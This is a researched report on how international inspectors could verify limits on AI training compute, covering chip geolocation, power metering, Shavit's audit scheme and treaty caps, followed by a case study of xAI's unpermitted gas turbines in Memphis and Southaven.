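Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, so a cautious checker would allow for 1,500 km.

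The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables take detours and routers and chips need time to respond. Someone cheating can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean that someone has smuggled the chip or that the network was busy.

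The test's usefulness depends on where the servers are. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, even with the 1,500 km limit. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi proves very little, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A Hanoi server could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds, and many chips that are in Vietnam would fail that test.

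The method has other gaps. Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is theft of the private key, because a thief could put the key in another device near the server and send the chip anywhere. A chip that never replies may be broken, in storage or in a forbidden country. A successful reply shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle, so it could have moved to an undeclared building in the same city.

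### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The United States may soon require checks on exported chips under the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval was still needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of early December 2026 it had not yet voted on this one.

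The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 does not force companies to build in location tracking, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It also lets the Secretary of Commerce waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. However, a release from the Act's supporters, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes it as requiring location verification.

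Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of signal-delay checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner could prepare for periodic visits, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is a good one, because the sample of 300 chips only works if the owner has no time to borrow missing chips from another site.

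The committee's text gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Eastland reports that the bill has changed little since, so if it became law in December 2026, the checks might not start until December 2027. They would apply to chips exported or transferred abroad, so the Act could help to detect diversion but would not provide a baseline for a pause in the United States, where most of the chips are.

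In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The company already had a product that does some of this tracking.

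That product is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA introduced in December 2025. Customers install it on their servers, and it sends data on the chips' condition, use and location to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA developed a way to estimate a chip's location partly from network delay. On the company's two newest generations of chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 is from an older generation and lacks this check.

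The software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. In November 2026 NVIDIA reportedly began to require it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software.

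Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Even if each of those 100,000 chips matched 2.3 H100s, together they would be about 1% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The new requirement should raise that share, but TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA gave no timetable for it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing.

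A neocloud that installs the software can show American export officials where its chips are, but officials cannot tell from the location who is renting them.

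## Checking that computers are off or within a cap

Inspectors who know where chips are still have to check whether they are running and what they are computing. A site's owner can make three kinds of claim about its chips. The easiest to check is that they are off, because a chip without power cannot compute. It is harder to check that they do only permitted work, such as answering questions with an existing model, because forbidden training can run on the same hardware. The hardest to check is that a training run stayed below a ceiling. A run looks the same just before and just after it passes 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors need its whole history. They also have to make sure that the owner has not reported one long run as several short ones.

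### Heat and electricity

Thermal images taken from a satellite or aircraft show how warm a building and its cooling equipment are, without the owner's cooperation. A closed site should be about the same temperature as its surroundings. The technique also works on generators, such as xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. But a warm roof shows only that something inside is using power, which could be chips training AI models, chips answering users or ordinary servers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite and aerial images only as a supplement to stronger methods, because an owner can evade them, for example by building underground.

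A power meter measures how much power a site uses, but the owner or the utility has to allow metering, and inspectors have to meter every supply, including on-site generators. Suppose a government declares that a site with 10,000 H100s is idle. At full load the site would draw about 10 MW. Idle servers still power their fans, memory and network equipment. Their draw depends on the hardware, but this example assumes 2 MW. If the meter shows an average of 4 MW over 30 days, the site has used twice the power expected of an idle site.

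The gap between idle and full load is 8 MW for 10,000 chips, or 0.8 kW per busy chip. The unexplained 2 MW could therefore keep 2,500 chips busy. At 40% utilisation, each would perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day:

2,500 chips × 30 days × 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total would be the same if all 10,000 chips had worked for a quarter of the month. It is close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from a research institute that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, puts that model's training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The supposedly idle site could have trained a similar model in about five weeks.

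The answer depends heavily on the assumed idle draw:

| Assumed draw without work | Unexplained power | Chips it could keep busy | Possible training in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 1 MW | 1,400 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 MW | 2 MW | 2,500 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 MW | 3 MW | 3,300 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0 MW (everything off) | 4 MW | 4,000 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

At 20% utilisation the figures in the last column would halve, and at 60% they would rise by half. None of them proves that anyone trained a model. The owner could say that the servers need more power at rest than the inspectors think, or that the chips were running weather simulations. An owner who had promised to switch the site off could not use either explanation, because the meter should read close to zero. A promise that chips will be "off" is therefore much easier to check than a promise that they will be "idle".

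Meters are also better at detecting violations of high caps than of low ones. An error of 1% of full load is 100 kW at this site, enough to power 125 busy chips, which could perform 1.3 × 10^23 operations in a month. That error hardly matters for a cap of 10^25 operations, since exceeding it within a month would take nearly the whole site. But ten chips could reach 10^22 operations in the same time, and no meter on a 10 MW supply would reliably detect them.

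Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult for inspectors to recognise training by its pattern of power use if a government is trying to deceive them, because the government could add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern. It would help if the owner let inspectors see the code for a short time, because they could then record the power pattern that each kind of work produces on that site's machines.

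### Inspectors, cameras and slow cables

Inspectors and cameras can resolve most of the uncertainty that a meter leaves about whether a site is off. Inspectors can check that the power supply is disconnected, seal the switches and film the room between visits. The owner has to allow all of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses these methods on a large scale, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals according to its own figures, quoted by Scher and colleagues. Once the chips are running, cameras reveal little about what they are being used for, because a rack of servers looks the same whether it is training a model or serving one.

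Inspectors can learn more from the network cables. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters, whereas a model in use mostly sends out text, which takes far less data. Inspectors can therefore limit the traffic as well as measure it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a finished model for its users, but the groups could not efficiently join in one large training run. This would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

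A slow cable between groups of chips can't prevent training within a group. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 226 days. Progress in distributed training would also weaken the method, because groups could train a model together without fast links.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

None of these methods can show how much computing went into one particular model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might establish this without taking the model or its training data away from the developer. The scheme relies on the fact that training changes a model's parameters at every step. The parameters at any moment are therefore a kind of fingerprint of everything the run has done so far. The check has six steps:

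1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, built-in software briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip records a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. If the moments were predictable, the owner could load a harmless model just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals.
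3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its hashes. An owner who does not want inspectors in the building can send the selected chips to a neutral site.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching copy and the transcript of the run it came from. Refusing to do so counts as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit.
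5. The inspectors select a few stretches of the run and compute them again, starting from one saved copy of the model and comparing their result with the next. The match has to be close but not exact, since hardware introduces small differences.
6. If the transcript holds up, it shows how much compute the run used, and the inspectors compare this with the rule.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly spends a year on a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chips' full speed that would take 314 of them, or 0.314% of the total. With a copy every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one in the past month. The number of chips that inspectors must check during the year for a 90% chance of finding one that was involved is then:

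ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771

Assuming full speed is cautious, because real runs are less efficient and so involve more chips, which makes them easier to find. Shavit's results for other cases show how quickly the work grows as the forbidden run gets smaller:

| Forbidden run | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
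| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

This calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a copy from the permitted part of a run doesn't prove a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to base the calculation on half the limit and check about twice as many chips.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. The stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, and checking it would take 156 inspectors by the same formula. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP would raise that to about 1,500, and each tripling of the world's chips would triple the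 number of inspectors needed.

The recomputation in step 5 is the least secure part of the scheme. It adapts an earlier technique for proving who trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. Shavit proposes some defences, such as requiring every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, so that a developer could not pass off the second half of a long run as a new one. But Shavit leaves open the central problem of finding a method that provably detects false transcripts at a reasonable cost.

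Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the built-in software to tell this work from AI training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the scheme could verify only the rest. Even a small exemption could be serious. If an owner with 100,000 H100s exempted a tenth of them, those 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Older chips without the necessary security features raise the same problem.

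### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues treat recomputation as part of a larger system of six largely independent "layers" of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of its own work | Current chips are probably not secure enough, and owners might have to replace them |
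| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data that chips exchange | The strongest version requires a redesign of the hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved, and the margin of error is wide |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
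| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three are close to ready because governments have long experience with them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers and manufacturers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. The most promising exception, in their view, is a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

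The record of hardware security supports this caution. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that emerged in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, even though both companies wanted their products to be secure. A government that owns the chips can also take them apart in private.

An owner could defeat the sensor layer by declaring inefficient work. Inspectors would add up all the work the owner declares and check whether it accounts for all the chips' time and power. Say a site with 10,000 H100s reports a month-long run at 20% utilisation, or 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the software really achieved 40%, the run would need only half the month, and the owner could use the other half for a secret run of the same size. Inspectors would have to argue that the declared run was unnecessarily slow, which is hard when honest projects have reported utilisation anywhere from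 18% to 56%.

Trials have so far tested parts of such a system. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined in which it used chips' security features to evaluate a model confidentially. The pilot provided useful experience in testing a model without seeing its parameters, but it does not show how much compute went into the model or what other chips were doing. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence doesn't check training runs against a limit.

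Combining layers of checks makes cheating harder than the weaknesses of each layer suggest. A state that wanted to disable the recording software on thousands of chips would need engineers, any of whom could reveal the plan. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on its Gemini models listed 1,254. However, a secret project could use a much smaller, carefully chosen team, and Baker and colleagues warn that there will be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

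### The caps that treaty drafters propose

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the strict caps in four 2025 proposals. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would set the cap at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both set it at 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25.

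| Proposal | Cap on a training run | H100s that could reach it in 30 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 1 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 960,000 | 1 GW |

Miotti et al. and Aguirre also propose limits on computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, these limits correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The lower limit would constrain a site long before the training cap did, but at the higher limit a site could reach 10^27 FLOP in 289 days at 40% utilisation. Inspectors can check a speed limit by counting chips, without knowing what the chips are used for, provided the owner can't link several sites together.

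Scher and colleagues set their cap below the size of leading models because nobody can predict how large a model must be to become dangerous, and because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models over time, and they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. That ban would be much harder to check than a cap, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

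Their draft also limits further training of existing models above 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP, because there are many such models (they counted between 50 and 100 in mid-2025) and anyone can download some of them. New training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would have to give inspectors access to the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began.

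Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Owners of smaller clusters could therefore stay outside the system with little risk of breaking the main cap.

All four remain proposals. The European Union's 10^25 threshold is legally binding, but it is not a cap. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposal does not exist, and they suggest starting with measures that build confidence between countries.

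### When inspectors can't tell, the power goes off

Many of these methods are unfinished, so a treaty needs a rule for cases in which inspectors can't establish what a site is doing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if the treaty's technical body decides that the available checks can't give enough assurance about some hardware, the owner has to switch it off. Inspectors, or another method the body approves, must then continually confirm that it stays off.

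Under the rule, inspectors only have to confirm that a disconnected building remains disconnected, which is much easier than working out whether a transcript is genuine or a run is suspiciously slow. The rule also gives the owner good reason to help resolve any doubts, because the owner can't use the chips until they are resolved. Without the rule, an owner could keep training while the inspectors argued about the evidence, and would benefit from making the evidence confusing.

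Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because operators can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. At a site that draws almost no power, the megawatt needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month would be obvious. The ten or so kilowatts needed for 10^22 might not be, so inspectors would still need seals and cameras. They would also have to count the chips, since an owner could remove some and run them elsewhere. For the same reason, the draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

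Switching chips off is easy to reverse, so a government that expelled the inspectors could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give other countries much more warning, perhaps a decade or more according to Scher and colleagues. They decided against this option because it would also end the harmless uses of existing models.

### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

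Companies and armies have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their computers. A leading model is worth a great deal of money, and anyone can steal it by copying its parameters. Shavit proposes running the recomputation on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have examined and that has no outside connections. The cluster would take in the developer's data and release only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order", because each side must be sure that the other has not tampered with it. Monitoring devices raise the same worry, since a sensor could hide a transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

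Military sites are harder to check. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities rely more on automatic checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Governments may not sign otherwise, but checks would then be weaker where a state could most easily hide a forbidden run. The switch-off rule could make up for this only if the technical body were willing to use it against an intelligence agency's data centre.

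The cost depends mainly on the method. Cameras and seals are cheap. Precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors, but one per rack would be enough if governments accepted a wider margin of error. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% increase in their computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase, and that arms-control agreements with the strictest possible checks can discourage countries from complying. Switching chips off also costs money, because idle hardware earns nothing. At $30,000 a chip, the 10,000-chip site in the example would contain $300 million of idle hardware.

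The hardest objection to answer is about sovereignty. Under the draft treaty, a French company would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model in France using 10^23 FLOP. Some versions would also let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely, and a country might reasonably fear that a rival would use this power in a dispute. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any such step. The main inducement Scher and colleagues offer is access to hardware. Members could buy and use chips under supervision, while there would be a presumption against selling any to countries that stayed out. Smaller countries would therefore have a strong reason to join, though they still wouldn't have an equal say.

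Scher and colleagues also cite precedents. The United States stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and a 1987 treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at sites where the United States and the Soviet Union had made intermediate-range missiles. But the nuclear inspectors work for their own government. Under the missile treaty's continuous monitoring, foreign inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former factory, but they couldn't enter the factory. Scher and colleagues accept that watching a data centre from its perimeter would provide only clues about its use, so an AI treaty would have to let foreign inspectors inside.

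## A claimed removal tested: xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Evidence from outside a site can be enough to check a simple claim. In Memphis, Tennessee, the question was how many gas turbines a data centre was running, which a thermal camera on an aircraft could show.

The data centre belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and became part of SpaceX in early 2026. xAI announced its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing turbines there. The restriction comes from the federal Clean Air Act, which is much older than the AI industry and prohibits building a major source of air pollution without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives the threshold for a major source as the potential to emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The rule is meant to keep the air clean,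 but it also limits how fast a company can get power for its chips.

### Colossus 1: 35 turbines and a permit for 15

In August 2024 the county health department had no permits on file for the turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by lawyers for the project's opponents. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. On 9 April the lawyers published aerial photographs of 35 turbines. Their combined capacity was 422 MW, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. Within days, Mayor Paul Young said only 15 were running. Thermal images taken on 24 April showed more than 30 running.

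The lawyers had an interest in a high number, but they could hardly have counted 30 hot turbines if there were only 15. The image records a single moment, so the mayor may have been right about the day he spoke. In that case, xAI would have had to start more than 15 extra turbines within about two weeks, during a public argument about them.

xAI began removing turbines in May, and Hardiman's *XAI removing some turbines in next two months* reported that more would follow. On 17 June the lawyers sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue, and on 2 July the county approved the permit for 15 turbines. xAI eventually removed 20 turbines and kept 15 with permits, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. xAI therefore did carry out the removal, although the data centre kept running.

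### Why the turbines left Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that backed the project, said xAI needed fewer turbines because a new substation had begun to supply 150 MW of grid power, and that the removal had nothing to do with criticism. The removal began before the NAACP's notice, which supports the Chamber's account.

But the substation alone doesn't explain the removal of all 20 turbines. The turbines averaged 12 MW each, so the substation's 150 MW would replace 12 or 13 of them. The Chamber expected about half of the remaining turbines to keep running until a second substation opened in the autumn. According to the lawyers' timeline, which gives no exact date, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after receiving the lawyers' notice. If xAI removed the last ones that summer, something other than grid power probably sped up the removal.

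The notice may have done so, and so may an expiring exemption. Hardiman explained that Memphis allowed temporary turbines to run without a permit for 364 days. xAI began installing turbines in June 2024, so the first would have reached that limit at about the time the notice arrived. This is an inference from the dates, but a turbine with neither a permit nor an exemption would have been easy to challenge in court.

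There is less evidence that public pressure had a direct effect. Hundreds of people attended a hearing on 25 April, and everyone who commented opposed the permit, but the county approved it. Most likely, xAI was able to remove the turbines because it had grid power, and the removal was complete because of the legal risk.

### Across the state line: 27, 33, 41, 59 and 69

On 16 July 2025, two weeks after the Memphis permit, xAI's affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power-plant site in Southaven, Mississippi. The site is about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre, but in another state and under another regulator. The first turbines arrived on 1 August. xAI again started with unpermitted turbines, this time with the state regulator's written agreement. The turbines served a new data centre, so xAI hadn't simply moved Colossus 1's power supply over the border.

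News reports have since given several totals for Southaven that seem to contradict each other. Most of them were correct on different dates. The best source is the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement of 30 July between the state and MZX Tech that lists every temporary turbine with its arrival date and expected output. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

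| Date | Temporary turbines | Expected output | When this count appeared in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW | Later |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | 505 MW | January 2026 |
| 25 March 2026 | 33 | 685 MW | By 6 May, when there were 54 |
| 9 June 2026 | 59 | 1,412 MW | 14 July, when there were 67 |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW | 30 July |

The NAACP's complaint dates all 27 turbines in the first group to 2025, while the state's list dates 26 of them to 18 December or earlier and the last to 6 January. The figure of 33 comes from *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a press release from Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's two legal teams. Reuters found the figure of 59 in regulators' correspondence, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026).

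Opponents' counts of the turbines were too low. When the NAACP sued on 14 April over "at least" 27 turbines, the site already had 37. Outsiders struggled to keep up partly because xAI didn't have to tell the state before it added more. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that the regulator confirmed this in May, when the total had reached 46. Asked whether there was any limit on the number, the regulator said it was "evaluating the situation".

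The figure of 41 refers to different machines. In March 2026 the state's permit board allowed xAI to build 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. The board upheld that permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Adding the 41 to the 69 would mix planned turbines with temporary ones on site.

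Lawsuits and public anger were probably not enough on their own to clear the Memphis site, because similar opposition did not stop xAI from expanding at Southaven. The NAACP sent a second notice of intent to sue on 13 February 2026, and four days later nobody spoke in favour of the project at a three-hour public hearing. xAI then added 42 turbines in four months. The company and its opponents were the same as in Memphis, but Colossus 2 had no comparable grid connection yet, and Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that it needed no permit.

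### What the thermal images prove

In late January 2026, a drone filmed 15 unpermitted turbines running at Southaven, according to *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since November. The two counts are compatible, because three of the 18 could have been off during the flight.

A thermal image shows that a turbine was hot when the image was taken, so it was running or had just stopped. It doesn't show how many hours the turbine ran that month, or at what output. Southaven's 27 turbines also differ in size, so any 15 of them would produce between 204 and 349 MW at full power, and less at part load. A 30 MW turbine produces 30 megawatt-hours if it runs at full power for one hour and about 263,000 if it does so all year, but a single image could look the same in both cases. Establishing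 the hours and output would take fuel records, generator meter readings or continuous emissions data.

Those gaps matter less for the permit question, because the legal threshold depends on what a plant could emit. The complaint estimates that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. An ordinary photograph showing the number and type of turbines is therefore strong evidence that the site needs a permit. The thermal images are evidence against a different defence, that most of the turbines were idle.

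### "Temporary" and "mobile"

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) set out the exemption in a letter of 29 July 2025, three days before the first turbines arrived. State rules require no air permit for a "mobile source", and MDEQ treated each turbine as one if it stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months.

The NAACP's lawyers argue that a state can't exempt machines that federal law covers. They point to a federal definition under which a turbine is stationary if it isn't "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The Southaven turbines can travel by road but stay in place while generating power. Each weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is more than 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs' description in Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

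The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) appeared to support this reading in January 2026. In a new rule for turbines, it said that even portable or temporary ones need permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. The EPA warned that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". MDEQ replied that the rule left permitting decisions to the states and did not change the decisions MDEQ had made. The EPA then declined to answer Floodlight's questions about the turbines and referred Floodlight to local authorities.

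Mississippi's twelve-month limit applied to each turbine rather than the site, so a company could have run a "temporary" power plant indefinitely by replacing every turbine once a year. The order of July 2026 closed this loophole by banning new arrivals after 15 July, but temporary turbines may operate at Southaven until 14 July 2027, almost two years after the first ones arrived.

The same order extended the deadline for 13 turbines to 31 December 2026, on the grounds that supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. Only the first three get the maximum of five months described in news reports. Four more get a little over four months, and the other six get about a month or less. According to the order, the 13 have pollution controls good enough to meet the permanent plant's limits. The extension therefore favours the cleaner machines, and it is modest, because the 13 supply 169 MW,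 a tenth of the temporary total. The original twelve-month limit still applied to the other 56 turbines.

### The promised removal

On 30 July xAI promised to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with the permanent plant, according to the Memphis Flyer. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) dates the promise to August, when the removal began. The first 11 turbines, the number due by the end of August, were gone by then, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026).

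The rest of the schedule is less impressive than the start. Those 11 turbines had an expected output of 273 MW, 16% of the total. Another 16 must stop in December 2026, which would leave 42 turbines with 1,197 MW at the beginning of 2027. That is more than twice the temporary capacity on site when the NAACP first threatened to sue over Southaven.

The order specifies most of the details that a vague announcement leaves out, including an exact baseline and a retirement date for every turbine. MZX Tech must report every two weeks which turbines it has shut down. A turbine that misses its date loses its exemption and needs a permit. However, the order requires no inspections to confirm the company's reports. MDEQ also agreed in the order that the turbines had not broken the state's permit rules.

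Removing the temporary turbines could mean cleaner air for the neighbours, but it does not require xAI to do less computing, so it should not be counted as a loss of computing capacity. In late November the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional public power company, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that Musk said this would add almost 1 GW, but that the TVA did not confirm the figure. If Musk is right, the grid and the permanent plant together would supply about 2.2 GW, compared with 1.7 GW from all 69 temporary turbines. Skidmore expects the new power to support an expansion of the data centre.

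### The lawsuit and the October rulings

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, require the best available pollution controls and impose a fine for each day of violation. On 6 May 2026 it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continues.

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile and that the states have "primary responsibility" for air quality standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). It also argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional.

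The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and claimed that it could end the case on its own. It argued that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided that none was necessary. It also cited national security, because the armed forces use a version of Grok. A Pentagon official told the court that the military's work would suffer if xAI could not keep improving the model. In July the EPA's administrator joined the department's motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*), although the agency's January rule supported the NAACP's position on permits.

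Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to have the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed. On 19 October she allowed the Justice Department to take part but ruled that the Clean Air Act does not let the department dismiss a private lawsuit on its own. She did not consider the department's national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she denied xAI's motion, holding that the NAACP may sue and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports.

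The second ruling removes xAI's main defence unless a higher court overturns it. But neither ruling found xAI liable, fined it or required it to switch off a turbine, and the emissions figures in the complaint remain allegations. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that MDEQ called the decision "not binding upon the agency" because MDEQ was not a party to the case. The agency promised to bring its policies into line with the law once the litigation ends.

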